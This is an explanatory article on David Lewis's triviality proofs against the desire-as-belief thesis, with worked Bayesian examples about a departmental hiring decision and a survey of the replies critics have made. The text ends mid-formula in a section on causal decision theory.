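# David Lewis's triviality result against desire as belief

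## What is the desire-as-belief thesis, and who might hold it?

The desire-as-belief thesis is the claim that a rational person wants something exactly as strongly as she believes it would be good. The American philosopher David Lewis (1941–2001) gave the claim its name and standard formulation, and argued against it in two papers in the journal *Mind* in 1988 and 1996. He proved that, except in a few trivial cases, the thesis is inconsistent with the usual Bayesian account of how a rational person changes her mind when she learns something. Philosophers call this kind of proof a triviality result. The debate that followed concerns both decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, and the much older question of whether reason alone can motivate anyone to act.

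Lewis's *Desire as belief* (1988, reprinted 1999) opens with an example in which a university department must choose between two job candidates, Meane and Neiss. Neiss is your old friend, affable, fair-minded and easy to work with. Meane is none of these things, but is a slightly better philosopher. You vote for Meane, against all your inclinations, because you believe that hiring Meane would be good, all things considered. Your belief seems to have overridden your desire to hire Neiss.

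That would count against the Humean theory of motivation, which descends from David Hume's remark that reason is the slave of the passions. On this theory, only desires motivate us. Beliefs guide us in getting what we want, but no belief requires a particular desire. Lewis, who was a Humean, answered that "there are desires and there are desires". Your wish to have Neiss down the corridor is warm, in that you feel enthusiasm and would enjoy its fulfilment. Your wish to hire the best candidate is cold, but it is still a desire, and it outweighed the warm one. In *Desire as belief II* (1996, reprinted 1999), Lewis found the same idea in Hume, who counted some calm states among the "passions".

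This reply is easy to make because Lewis used the word "desire" for every state that moves us. He admitted that Humeanism, understood this way, might be trivially true. Adrian Piper, in *The Belief-Desire Model of Motivation*, remarked that we may use words as we like, "as Humpty Dumpty observed". But the broad usage still shows where Humeans and anti-Humeans could really disagree. An anti-Humean can grant that a cold desire moved you to vote for Meane, but claim that this desire was the same thing as your belief about what would be good, or that you could not rationally have had the belief without the desire. A Humean thinks that someone could share all your beliefs about Meane, be perfectly rational, and not care. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, connect the Humean view with Hume's general denial of necessary connections between distinct things.

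### Credence, desirability and learning

Lewis tested the anti-Humean claim by translating it into decision theory, where belief and desire both come in degrees. An agent's *credence* in a proposition A, written C(A), is her degree of belief in it, a probability between 0 and 1. Her credence in B given A is C(B|A) = C(A & B)/C(A).

The *desirability* of A, written V(A), measures how much she wants A to be true. Lewis took his account of it from Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965). A proposition can usually come true in several ways, and its desirability is the average of the desirabilities of those ways, each weighted by how likely the agent thinks it is given A:

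V(A) = Σᵢ V(A & Eᵢ) · C(Eᵢ|A)

Here the Eᵢ are alternatives of which exactly one must be true. Suppose A is the hiring of Meane, and what matters to you is whether Meane will keep producing good work. You assign a value of 0.9 to a productive Meane and 0.2 to an idle one. If your credence that Meane will stay productive, given the appointment, is 0.7, then V(A) = 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.69.

Now a letter of reference arrives. By the Bayesian rule of *conditionalization*, when you learn E and nothing more, your new credence in any B should be your old C(B|E). Suppose your credence was 0.5 that the letter would be glowing, and 0.45 that it would be glowing *and* Meane would stay productive. (For simplicity, suppose you think neither depends on whether the department makes the appointment.) You open the letter and find that it is glowing. Your credence that Meane will stay productive rises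 to 0.45/0.5 = 0.9, and the desirability of the appointment rises with it, to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.83.

You want the appointment more than you did, although you care about the same things. Collins (1996), in *Supposition and Choice*, calls this a doxastic change in value, one due to a change of belief, and contrasts it with a valuational change, in which the underlying values shift. A Humean can accept all of this, because your beliefs have changed how much you want a means to your ends, and neither Jeffrey's formula nor the rule for learning determines which ends you should have.

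### The thesis as an equation

What the anti-Humean adds is a constraint tying V to credences about goodness. For each proposition A, let Å (Lewis's "A-halo") be the proposition that A would be good. *Desire-as-Belief* is then the equation

V(A) = C(Å)

together with a claim about how widely it holds. Hájek and Pettit spell that claim out: for every proposition A there is a proposition Å such that, for every pair of credence function C and value function V that a rational agent might have, V(A) = C(Å). The order matters a great deal. Å comes first, and one and the same Å must then serve for all rational states of mind. If we could instead choose a new Å to suit each state of mind, the thesis would be almost empty, since for any level of desire there is likely to be *some* proposition or other that the agent believes to just that degree. Lewis saw this himself and thought no anti-Humean should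 celebrate so easy a victory.

On Hájek and Pettit's reading, Å is the same for everybody. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, thinks Lewis meant to let it differ between agents, so that two people with identical beliefs might still want different things. This affects whether the thesis secures a single objective good for everyone. It matters less for the inconsistency, which arises as long as Å stays the same while one agent learns.

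Credences run from 0 to 1, but desirabilities need not, so the equation makes sense only for agents whose desirabilities have an upper and a lower limit and can therefore be put on the same scale. Hájek and Pettit note that the numbers are still somewhat arbitrary, because the same agent has other, equally correct representations on which the two sides of the equation differ. The anti-Humean therefore has to claim that credence and desirability match on one suitable choice of scale.

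In the example, you wanted Meane's appointment to degree 0.69 before you read the letter. Under the thesis, your credence that the appointment would be good was also 0.69, and it must be 0.83 after you read the letter. Desirability is an average over only the cases where A is true, while C(Å) is a credence that also covers the cases where A is false. There is no obvious reason why quantities defined so differently should always change by the same amount, and Lewis proves that they do not.

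### Three readings of "to the extent that"

The slogan that a rational person desires things "just to the extent that" she believes they would be good is ambiguous, because belief comes in degrees and goodness presumably does too. Piller (2000), in *Doing What Is Best*, illustrates the difference with a phone. Being quite sure that your phone works only half the time is different from thinking there is an even chance that it works perfectly. Collins distinguishes three versions of the thesis according to whether belief or goodness varies by degree.

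Suppose first that only goodness does. Write u(A) for how good A objectively is, on a scale from 0 to 1. The thesis would be that an agent desires A to degree x if and only if she is certain that u(A) = x. Collins refutes this with a manoeuvre from the statistician Leonard Savage, who credited it to Max Woodbury. Imagine that you are split evenly between two hypotheses about hiring Meane, that its goodness is 0.9 and that its goodness is 0.1. On the hypothesis of 0.9 you should want it to degree 0.9, and on the other to degree 0.1. Averaging over your uncertainty, you want it to degree

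0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

By the thesis, you must then be certain that the appointment's goodness is 0.5. But you have ruled out every value except 0.9 and 0.1, so you are certain that it is not 0.5. The refutation works without these particular numbers. You must want the appointment to some degree, and the thesis implies that you are certain it is good to exactly that degree. No rational person could then be in any doubt about how good anything is, which Collins rightly calls absurd.

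Lewis's official version lets belief come in degrees but treats goodness as all or nothing, and V(A), how strongly someone desires A, equals their credence that A is good. Someone unsure whether hiring Meane would be good can satisfy this by wanting it moderately.

We can also let both vary. Desire then matches the *expected* goodness of A, the average of its possible degrees of goodness weighted by credence, or Σₓ x · C(u(A) = x). The divided voter's desire is then 0.5, with no certainty required. If goodness can only be 1 or 0, this sum reduces to C(Å), so Lewis's version is a special case. Collins keeps to the special case, saying that the argument carries over to the general one "straightforwardly (though tediously)", and Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, also regards the simplification as harmless. By contrast, Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation,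 and Invariance*, reject every version with only two levels of goodness but defend one with many. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposes a thesis about expected goodness that is consistent with decision theory.

### Who has a stake in it

Piper complained that Lewis cited nobody who actually held the view he attacked, and she could see little to recommend the view. One can sincerely believe that a fair redistribution of wealth would be good and still want to keep one's own unfair share, or think that trading in the car would be good and still want to keep one's 1956 Volkswagen for ever.

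If the thesis described how people actually think, examples like these would be enough to refute it, without a theorem. Bradley and Stefánsson, following Ruth Weintraub, therefore take it as a claim about what rationality requires. On this reading, Piper's car owner can exist, but he is not fully rational.

This reading is awkward for Lewis's framing, because some Humeans can accept the thesis too. Bradley and Stefánsson quote Michael Smith, a well-known defender of the Humean theory, who wrote in 1987 that Humeans need not deny that rationality requires certain beliefs and desires to occur together. They deny that the two are a single state, or that no one could have the belief without the desire. Other Humeans have less room to accept the thesis. Sinhababu's *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended* includes in the theory the claim that reasoning can change a desire only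 if another desire is among the premises. On this view, someone who believes that A is good but does not want it cannot reason from the belief alone to the desire.

Piller thinks Lewis ignored the distinction because he was a functionalist about the mind. For Lewis, a state counts as a belief or a desire partly because of its rational relations to other states, so a theory of motivation is much the same as a theory of *rational* motivation. That seems right as an account of Lewis, but it gives readers who aren't functionalists no reason to call the thesis anti-Humean.

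Philosophers who do identify desires with beliefs have mostly worked outside decision theory. In *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, Gregory (2017) holds that to want to do something just is to believe that you have a reason to do it. He attributes similar views to Lloyd Humberstone, David McNaughton and John McDowell, and leaves Lewis's objection for another occasion. He later expanded the view into a book, *Desire as Belief* (2021). Milona's review of the book explains that Gregory prefers reasons to goodness partly because of David Velleman's example of Satan, who may want what he takes to be evil but presumably sees some reason to pursue it. On Gregory's account, a desire is strong when the agent believes the reason to be weighty. The degree is therefore part of what the agent believes, as it was in Collins's refuted version, so a critic should ask Gregory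 about an agent who is unsure how weighty her reasons are. However, Gregory has not committed himself to Lewis's equation, and the proof does not apply directly to his view.

Graham Oddie suggested that Lewis's result matters to cognitivists in ethics generally, who hold that judgements about value are genuine beliefs. Even those who deny that such beliefs motivate us, he thought, will want to keep an ideal of harmony, in which a well-functioning person wants each thing just as much as she believes it good. If Lewis is right, no one can be sure of staying in harmony while also revising her beliefs as a Bayesian should. Williams adds that the result doesn't rule out harmony at a given moment. The worry is that a small piece of news could end it. Oddie argued in 1994 that Lewis's argument was unsound, but wrote that if it were sound, it would come about as close as any argument could to reducing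 realism about value to absurdity.

Those who reject realism face the problem too. Williams points out that expressivists, for whom calling a thing good expresses a desire for it, also need what we call the belief that it is good to match the desire for it. Bradley and Stefánsson make a similar case about subjectivists. If Å means "A would satisfy this agent's considered desires", the thesis becomes a requirement that many subjectivists would impose on an ideally rational person. The proof still works on that reading, provided that the agent can be unsure what would satisfy her. A subjectivist could try to deny that she can be unsure, but people are often surprised by what satisfies them.

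The objection that Lewis picked the wrong target remains. Weintraub pressed it in *Desire as belief, Lewis notwithstanding* (2007), and Campbell lists Daskal, Broome and Price among the others who doubt that the equation is a plausible or attractive form of anti-Humeanism. The bluntest version is that no sensible anti-Humean would accept the equation. The objection has some merit, because someone may think that you cannot rationally believe Meane's appointment to be good and be wholly indifferent to it, without also thinking that the strength of your desire must exactly equal your credence.

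Williams finds the talk of straw men unhelpful. Anti-Humeans believe in *some* systematic relation between desire and belief, and many of them accept that decision theory describes how desires and beliefs work together. It is therefore natural to try to state their view in terms of credences and desirabilities, and V(A) = C(Å) is the obvious first attempt. If it fails, anti-Humeans have no agreed way to state their position to decision theorists, even as a toy model, and decision theorists cannot study how an anti-Humean agent would choose. This is a more modest use of the proof than refuting anti-Humeanism, and it holds up even if no anti-Humean accepted the equation. Hájek and Pettit note that Lewis's stated aim was also modest, since he set out to defend Humeanism against only "one sort of opponent".

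## How does Lewis's proof work?

Lewis gave two proofs, one in 1988 and one in 1996. Hájek and Pettit quote him as later calling the first "needlessly complicated". The 1996 proof is easier to follow because it takes only a few lines and uses ordinary conditionalization. Lewis first shows that if desire is to keep matching belief, A can never be evidence for or against its own goodness. He then finds a piece of news that would make A such evidence.

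### Learning that A is true

Let A be the proposition that Meane gets the job, so Å is the proposition that this would be good. C and V describe your state of mind now, and C₁ and V₁ describe it after you learn that Meane got the job.

1. V(A) = C(Å), by Desire-as-Belief.
2. V₁(A) = C₁(Å), by Desire-as-Belief again. The thesis covers every rational state of mind, and you do not become irrational by learning who got the job.
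3. C₁(Å) = C(Å|A), by conditionalization.
4. V₁(A) = V(A), by *Invariance*, the premise that learning that A is true does not change how desirable A is.
5. Therefore C(Å|A) = C(Å).

Philosophers call this conclusion *Independence*. Lines 2 to 4 also give V(A) = C(Å|A), an equation that some anti-Humeans prefer to Lewis's. Lewis did not object to that step, and used the rest of the proof to argue against Independence.

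V(A) is calculated from credences that already assume A, so learning A does not change them. If you also value each complete way things could turn out just as you did before, V(A) cannot change. People often lose interest in things once they have them, but V(A) does not measure that kind of craving. If the department had announced Meane's appointment before the letter of reference arrived, you would still have wanted the appointment to degree 0.69. Williams and Wolfgang Schwarz both derive Invariance from Jeffrey's formula in this way, although several critics reject it.

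Independence is already hard to believe. If you think that your department usually chooses well, the news that it chose Meane should make you more confident that the appointment would be good. Independence rules out this opinion, as well as the opinion that the department usually chooses badly. A defender of the thesis could reply that a rational person has no such opinions, but Lewis next shows that a rational person could not avoid acquiring them.

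### Learning "A or Å"

Suppose you give credence 1/4 to each of the four combinations of A and Å. Your credence in Å is then 1/2, and so is your credence in Å given A, as Independence requires. Now a colleague whom you trust completely tells you only that if the department passes Meane over, it will be passing over a good appointment. This amounts to "A or Å". It rules out the combination in which Meane does not get the job and the appointment would not have been good. By conditionalization, you divide your credence equally among the remaining three.

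| | Before | After learning "A or Å" |
|---|---|---|
| A and Å | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| A and not Å | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Å and not A | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| neither | 1/4 | 0 |
| **Credence in Å** | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| **Credence in Å given A** | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Independence now fails. But you are still rational, so the five-line argument also applies to your new state of mind, and it implies that Independence holds. This is a contradiction, so we must reject at least one of the premises. Lewis thought that nobody should give up Bayesian learning to save Desire-as-Belief.

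This step assumes that you could learn "A or Å" and nothing more. However, other evidence would also make your credence in Å differ from your credence in Å given A. In *Desire-as-belief revisited*, Bradley and List (2009) suppose you learn that A and Å are not both true. With the same starting credences, your credence in Å falls to 1/3, while your credence in Å given A falls to 0.

Russell and Hawthorne (2015), in *General Dynamic Triviality Theorems*, give a shorter argument that bypasses Independence. The desirability of A depends only on the cases in which A is true, and your colleague's news ruled out only a case in which A is false. So V(A) is still 1/2. But C(Å) is now 2/3, and desire no longer matches belief. The argument needs a slightly broader premise than Invariance, namely that V(A) does not change when you learn something that A entails. (Invariance is the special case in which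 you learn A itself.)

The two sides could stay equal only if the news did not raise your credence in Å. If you give Å some credence, you must therefore have been certain of "A or Å" from the start. Russell and Hawthorne call this the Pessimistic Conclusion, that whatever is not good must be the case. You would have to be sure that if appointing Meane would be bad, the department will do it.

### Weaker versions of the thesis

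Hájek and Pettit argue that the thesis can't be saved by requiring only that desire be close to belief, or proportional to it, because the two can differ greatly and either can be the larger. Suppose your credence is only 0.01 that Meane will get the job and 0.1 that the appointment would be good, and you treat the two as independent. You want the appointment to degree 0.1. When you learn "A or Å", your credence in Å rises to 0.1/0.109, or about 0.92, but your desire stays at 0.1.

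Desire can also exceed belief. Suppose your credence in Å starts at 0.9 and you learn "A or not Å". Your credence in Å drops to 0.009/0.109, or about 0.08, while you still want the appointment to degree 0.9, so the two are no longer even approximately equal. They aren't proportional either, because the ratio of desire to belief starts at 1 in both cases but ends near 0.11 in the earlier case and near 11 in this one. No rule that always pairs a stronger belief with a stronger desire will work, because in these cases your belief changes a great deal and your desire does not change at all.

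The problem also arises without numerical degrees of belief. As Bradley and Stefánsson note, Collins showed in 1988 that a version of the thesis for all-or-nothing belief conflicts with plausible constraints on how such beliefs should change. Russell and Hawthorne get similar results by assuming that the order in which you learn things makes no difference and that learning the same thing twice adds nothing.

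One modest principle that Russell and Hawthorne test, Good News, requires only that if you learn that A is good, you should then want A more than you want things as they are. Suppose A is the proposition that Meane got the job, and you already know it. For you, A's being true is then no different from things as they are, so you cannot want it more. If you now learn that the appointment is good, you violate Good News. It follows that A and "A is good" cannot both be live possibilities for you or, as Russell and Hawthorne put it, that what is good cannot be true. An obvious repair is to apply Good News only to propositions that you do not yet know to be true, and this argument would not work against the repaired principle. The same repair would not save Desire-as-Belief from their shorter argument, in which you never become certain of A.

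### What "trivial" means

Lewis's proof does not apply to every conceivable agent. Williams requires the agent to give some credence to each of the four combinations of A and Å, and remarks that if the desire-as-belief thesis holds only when the agent has completely ruled out one of them, "surely the game is already up".

Arló Costa, Collins and Levi (1995) made the exception precise in *Desire-as-belief implies opinionation or indifference*. As Collins restates their theorem, an agent who satisfies the thesis and continues to satisfy it as she learns must be either *opinionated* or *indifferent*. An opinionated agent is certain that the world is one particular way, specified in every detail. An indifferent agent desires everything equally.

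The appointment shows why these are the ways out. Suppose you are unsure whether Meane will get the job and whether that would be good. By Independence, you must give some credence to all four combinations, and learning "A or Å" would then make your desire for the appointment differ from your belief that it would be good. To keep them equal, you must be certain either that the appointment would be good or that it would not, so its desirability must be exactly 1 or 0. The same goes for every other proposition you are unsure about.

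Now suppose the department might still hire Meane, hire Neiss, or hire nobody. If hiring Meane has desirability 1 and hiring Neiss has desirability 0, then the desirability of hiring *one or the other* is a weighted average of the two, strictly between 0 and 1. But you are unsure about that proposition too, so its desirability must also be 1 or 0. Hiring Meane and hiring Neiss must therefore be equally desirable, and by the same reasoning so must hiring nobody. So you can be unsure which outcome will happen only if you are indifferent between them.

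A theory of motivation has to cover ordinary rational people, who are unsure about many things and care how they turn out. The equation has solutions, but none of them describes such a person. This is why philosophers call the result a triviality result, although Lewis also wrote of the thesis collapsing into contradiction.

### The 1988 proof

Conditionalization applies when you become certain of something. Often you don't. You might talk to Meane over lunch and come away more confident that Meane will stay productive, without there being any one proposition that you have learned for certain. Richard Jeffrey proposed a more general rule for such cases. Let E be the proposition that Meane will stay productive, and let x be your new credence in E. By *Jeffrey conditionalization*, your new credence in any proposition B is

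C(B|E) · x + C(B|not E) · (1 − x).

If x is 1, this is ordinary conditionalization on E. Byrne and Hájek point out in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory* that Lewis's 1988 proof assumes that a rational person may change her mind in this way.

Applied to Å, the rule gives

new C(Å) = C(Å|E) · x + C(Å|not E) · (1 − x).

This is a linear function of x, so its graph is a straight line. The desirability of A changes differently, because its weights are your new credences in E and not-E *given A*. To find these, you have to divide by your new credence in A:

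new V(A) = [V(A & E) · C(A|E) · x + V(A & not E) · C(A|not E) · (1 − x)] / [C(A|E) · x + C(A|not E) · (1 − x)].

The formula divides one linear function of x by another, so its graph is usually a curve. It assumes that the desirabilities of A & E and A & not-E stay fixed while x changes. Bradley and Stefánsson trace this assumption to the 1988 paper's restricted form of Invariance, which covers only maximally specific propositions, those that settle every question.

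Suppose, as before, that a productive Meane is worth 0.9 to you and an idle one 0.2. For the thesis to hold when you are certain of E or certain of not E, C(Å|E) must be 0.9 and C(Å|not E) must be 0.2. Suppose also that the department is a fairly good judge of whether Meane would stay productive, so you think it will appoint Meane with probability 0.8 if Meane would, and with probability 0.4 otherwise.

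| Your credence that Meane will stay productive | C(Å) | V(A) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Desire matches belief only when your credence in E is 0 or 1. In between, you want the appointment more than you believe it would be good, because the appointment would be a sign that Meane will stay productive. For example, when your credence in E is 0.7, your credence in E given A is about 0.82, and V(A) depends on the higher figure.

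A little algebra shows when the line and the curve coincide throughout. Set the two expressions equal and multiply both sides by the denominator. The belief side now contains a term in x², which the desire side lacks. Its coefficient is

[C(A|E) − C(A|not E)] · [C(Å|E) − C(Å|not E)],

and this must be zero. So either E makes no difference to whether A is true, or E makes no difference to whether A would be good. The letter of reference was harmless because you thought that Meane's future productivity had no bearing on the department's decision. If E bears on both, the two sides can agree for at most two values of x, and almost any shift in your confidence will separate them.

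The 1996 proof is simpler and does not need Jeffrey's rule, but it involves learning "A or Å", and a critic may doubt that anyone ever learns exactly that. The 1988 proof has the advantage of using an ordinary change of opinion, such as one about whether a colleague will keep working.

### The parallel with conditionals

Lewis had proved a similar result in 1976 about sentences of the form "if A, then B". Stalnaker's Thesis, named after Robert Stalnaker, holds that your credence in such a conditional should equal your credence in B given A. Lewis proved that no connective satisfies this equation "in general", "except in trivial cases" (Mura 2021, *Bypassing Lewis Triviality Results*).

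Russell and Hawthorne give a short version of this proof too. Suppose you learn that Neiss will not complain. Your credence that Neiss will complain, given that Meane gets the job, is now 0. By Stalnaker's Thesis, your credence in the conditional "if Meane gets the job, Neiss will complain" is also 0. So before the news, you must have been certain that the conditional was false unless Neiss was going to complain. That is absurd, because you can be confident that Neiss would complain if Meane got the job and still doubt that Neiss will complain, since Meane may not get it.

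"Trivial" also has a technical sense here. In *Probabilities of Conditionals II* (1986), Lewis considered an agent whose possible evidence consists of a fixed list of alternatives. He called a case trivial if no proposition compatible with all of those alternatives would change her credence in any of them. He thought we could be sure that real bodies of evidence are not like that.

In both results, the credence in one fixed proposition must keep matching a quantity that depends only on the cases in which A is true. Collins groups the two theses as attempts to replace an attitude with a belief about something objective. Collins also lists some less promising candidates, including terror as belief about "objective ghastliness".

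In one special case, the 1976 result applies directly to Desire-as-Belief. Suppose that every complete outcome is worth either 1 or 0 to you, and let G be the proposition that the outcome is worth 1. Then V(A) is C(G|A), so Desire-as-Belief requires Å to be a proposition whose credence always equals C(G|A). The 1976 result rules this out. By the reasoning about Neiss, you would have to be certain that Meane's appointment would be good only if things in fact turn out well, even if Meane never gets the job. Campbell observes that Lewis could have argued this way, but thinks the argument would have been insecure because the earlier results are controversial.

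Hájek has compared the two debates at length and finds that they have developed in remarkably similar ways, so philosophers working on one can borrow ideas from the other. The history of the debate over conditionals should make both sides cautious. In *Triviality Pursuit*, he describes a thesis that philosophers have apparently refuted many times and revived more than once, then adds a new refutation.

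A popular reply to the triviality results about conditionals is to deny that conditionals have truth conditions, as Lewis did, following Ernest Adams. On this view, being confident in a conditional does not consist in believing a proposition. Russell and Hawthorne note that a similar view of value judgements is natural. But Lewis warned that denying truth conditions does not block the proofs by itself, and that defenders of this reply must also change some of the laws of probability for the sentences in question. An anti-Humean has a further reason to hesitate, because she wanted to explain desire by a belief about what is good, and on this view there is no proposition Å for her to believe.

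## Can the proof's premises be rejected?

Lewis expected anyone who saw the contradiction to give up Desire-as-Belief, but a defender can try rejecting another premise instead. Critics have attacked Invariance, the use of Jeffrey's formula to measure desire, and the assumption that you could learn "A or Å" and nothing more.

### Invariance

In 1988 Lewis defended Invariance by considering the fully specific ways in which A could be true. Learning A can change V(A) only by changing the value of one of these cases. Lewis argued that this can't happen, even if learning A changes your mind about what is good, because a fully specific case already settles what is good in it, so your own opinion about goodness doesn't affect its value. In his words, "We just follow the built-in hypothesis." He imagined a case in which pain is the only good thing and we are all about to suffer excruciating pain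 for ever. He said he had to value that case highly, although he thought that pain is in fact no good. His opinion was a reason to think the case very unlikely, but not to value it less.

Bradley and Stefánsson find this argument seductive but misleading. The defence works only if the case specifies both how good pain is and how good the whole case is, including everything it specifies about goodness. This requires propositions that make claims about their own goodness. An anti-Humean can believe that rain tomorrow would be good without accepting that there is a further proposition that it would be good for rain to be good. This objection seems right, but it removes only one argument for Invariance. Williams gets the same result by assuming that the agent's values for complete outcomes stay fixed while she learns.

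Bradley and Stefánsson's main objection, which Stefánsson (2014), in *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability*, had already developed, is that Invariance conflicts with Jeffrey's own theory. Consider a tautology, a proposition that is bound to be true, such as "Meane gets the job or does not". By Jeffrey's formula,

V(tautology) = V(A) · C(A) + V(not A) · C(not A).

Once you are certain of A, the second term is zero and V(A) equals the desirability of the tautology. Jeffrey assumed that this was a constant, by convention zero. On the standard reading, which Leonard Savage suggested to him, desirability measures how welcome a piece of news would be, and a tautology is never news. It follows that anything you become certain of moves to the same neutral value. (Stefánsson notes that Jeffrey's book also contains a thesis that implies Invariance, so the book may not be consistent on this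 point.)

Ordinary judgements give the objection some support. If you are almost sure you will survive the day, the news that you will is not exciting, though the opposite news would be devastating. You also wouldn't give up anything to bring about what you know has already happened.

James Joyce, a causal decision theorist, prefers a measure on which something can still be desirable when you take its truth for granted. Bradley (2022), in *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions*, replies that Joyce's measure is absolute, while his own is relative. On Bradley's measure, the desirability of B given A is V(A & B) − V(A), the difference B makes once A is in place, so the desirability of A given A is always zero. On Joyce's measure, it is the desirability of the situation in which both A and B are true. Bradley agrees that both measures may be of interest, although he finds it odd that Joyce combines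 an absolute measure of desirability with the usual relative measure of probability.

Suppose Meane's appointment is worth 0.69 to you, its not happening is worth 0.49, and you think the two equally likely. Your prospects as a whole are worth 0.59, and the appointment would improve them by 0.1. Once the appointment is announced, your prospects are worth 0.69, and it no longer improves them. You can measure its desirability by its worth, which stayed at 0.69, or by the improvement it brings, which fell from 0.1 to zero. Schwarz therefore treats the dispute as one about which scale to use, and warns against drawing substantive conclusions from it.

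Desire-as-Belief requires desire to match credence on some scale, but the critics' scale would not help as long as Å stays fixed. Suppose the tautology has some constant desirability k, and you think that the appointment might happen and be good, and that it might happen and not be good.

1. If you learn that A and Å are both true, your credence in Å is 1, so V(A) = 1 by Desire-as-Belief. You are also certain of A, so V(A) = k. Therefore k = 1.
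2. If you learn instead that A is true and Å is false, your credence in Å is 0, so V(A) = 0. You are again certain of A, so V(A) = k. Therefore k = 0.

A constant cannot be both 1 and 0. This argument does not use Invariance, and its main premise is the one that led the critics to reject Invariance. A defender would need a scale on which neither the tautology nor the complete outcomes keep a constant value to escape both this argument and Lewis's, and she would have to explain what such numbers measure. Bradley and Stefánsson let the content of propositions about goodness change as the agent learns, as Hájek and Pettit had suggested, rather than try to rescue the simple thesis.

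Bradley and Stefánsson trace the idea that desire ends with possession to Plato's *Symposium*, where Socrates remarks that nobody desires what he already has. *Nonbelief and the desire-as-belief thesis* (2008) gives a related proof that doesn't use numbers. It shows that a version of this remark, that you cannot desire what you already believe to be true, is incompatible with Desire-as-Belief, the view that desiring something amounts to believing a proposition about its value. Suppose you want Meane to get the job, and then come to believe that Meane got it, without giving up any of your earlier beliefs. You still believe that the appointment is good, so Desire-as-Belief implies that you still desire it, but the version of Socrates's remark implies that you cannot. Anyone who rejects Invariance because she agrees with Socrates therefore has a new reason to reject Desire-as-Belief.

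### What you can learn

Lewis's proof and the argument about tautologies both involve learning something about what is good. Bradley and List show that the contradiction disappears if you learn only facts and think that facts are no evidence about values. They divide each possible world into a factual state, which covers all the physical facts, and an evaluative state, which covers what is good. Your credence in a world is your credence in its factual state multiplied by your credence in its evaluative state, so no factual discovery can change your mind about values. If A is purely factual and Å purely evaluative, Independence holds and continues to hold whatever facts you learn. You can't learn "A or Å" in their model, because it mixes fact and value.

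Many philosophers think that the facts fix what is good, in which case factual and evaluative states could not be combined freely. Bradley and List answer that we don't know which theory of value is correct, so for all we know the same facts could go with different values.

The construction works less well for ordinary propositions like Meane's appointment. Let p be the proposition that Meane gets the job and stays productive, and q the proposition that Meane gets it and idles. Suppose that p has desirability 0.9 and q has desirability 0.1. If you think them equally likely, "p or q" has desirability 0.5. A letter of reference then makes p three times as likely as q, and the desirability of "p or q" rises to

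0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

But "p or q" is just the proposition that Meane gets the job. The letter was purely factual, so if the goodness of the appointment is a purely evaluative matter, your credence that the appointment is good must still be 0.5. Your desire has therefore changed without a matching change in belief, even though you learned nothing about values.

Bradley and List say in a footnote that the least objectionable version of the desire-as-belief thesis covers only fully specific factual propositions. Such a proposition leaves no factual question open, so there are no better and worse ways for the facts to make it true. For other propositions, how much someone desires the proposition may differ from how strongly they believe it is good. This version is consistent, but it doesn't cover the propositions that departments vote on, because none of them specifies a complete history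 of the world.

The independence of fact and value also has the drawback that you can't treat facts as evidence about value. A wise friend's approval of Meane is a fact, and you would normally take it as evidence that the appointment would be good. With Bradley and List's credences you can't, because no fact you learn, including facts about testimony, experience or argument, can bear on your values. A defender also can't combine their construction with the constant tautology. If learning A always moves V(A) to k, and learning A never changes your credence in Å, then V(A) must have been k from the start. The same is true of every factual proposition, so you would be indifferent between them all.

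Bradley and List reply that Invariance loses its appeal where facts and values are correlated, so Lewis's argument is valid only where it is unsound. They give the example of scoring a decathlon. If you are a poor sprinter and a good high-jumper, you would prefer a scoring system that favours high-jumpers, but on learning that you will do well in the sprint, you might prefer one that favours sprinters. However, this example shows only that a factual discovery can change which scoring system you want. Once the results and the scoring system are both fixed, the discovery does not change your score, and Lewis's Invariance needs only this kind of stability.

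Williams restricts learning less drastically. He distinguishes the claim that we should learn by conditionalization from the much stronger claim that any proposition could be all you learn. Lewis's proof needs the stronger claim. Perhaps nobody could learn that Meane got the job without some change in their views about what is good, all things considered. Williams thinks this is the best place to resist the proof, and that we need a more sophisticated account of learning.

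That account would have to cover more than strange disjunctions. In the 1988 proof, desire and belief stop matching because you become more confident that Meane will keep working, and people change their minds in this way all the time. The defender must hold either that such a change is irrational by itself or that it always changes your views about goodness by exactly enough to restore the match. Without an independent reason to expect that further change, the restriction seems designed to protect the thesis. Williams also reports Andrew McGonigal's suggestion that someone whose belief no longer matches her desire has stopped using the full concept of goodness. She would be fully rational, but would be thinking about the same proposition with a poorer concept.

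In *Jeffrey conditionalization, the principal principle, the desire as belief thesis*, Nissan-Rozen (2013) argues that Lewis's standard would also rule out one of his own principles, the Principal Principle. This principle ties credence to objective chance, so if you are certain that a coin has a 0.9 chance of landing heads, your credence in heads should normally be 0.9. Nissan-Rozen shows that an agent who satisfies the principle can violate it after a Jeffrey conditionalization, the kind of update Lewis used in 1988.

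For example, suppose you think a coin's chance of heads was equally likely to have been 0.9 or 0.1. Your credence in heads is 0.5, and your credence in heads given the 0.9 hypothesis is 0.9. After the coin lands, you glimpse it unclearly, and your credence in heads rises to 0.8. By Jeffrey's rule, your credence in heads given the 0.9 hypothesis becomes 0.72/0.74, or about 0.97, although the principle links that hypothesis to a credence of 0.9.

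Lewis has a reply to this example, because he restricted the Principal Principle to people without "inadmissible" evidence, and a glimpse of the result looks inadmissible. Still, we don't reject the Principal Principle just because some evidence overrides it, so we shouldn't reject Desire-as-Belief for that reason alone either. But there is a good explanation of why a glimpse of the coin should override your opinion about its chances. A defender of Desire-as-Belief needs a similar explanation of why news about Meane's work habits should override the link between wanting the appointment and believing it good.

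### Evidential and causal desirability

In the 1988 example, desire exceeded belief because the appointment was a *sign* that Meane will stay productive, although it would do nothing to make Meane productive. Jeffrey's formula is evidential, and counts what A would indicate as well as what it would bring about. Causal decision theory counts only what A would bring about. It replaces C(w|A), your credence in an outcome w given A, with C_A(w), your credence in w on the supposition that A *were* true:

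U(A) = Σ_w v(w) · C_A(w)

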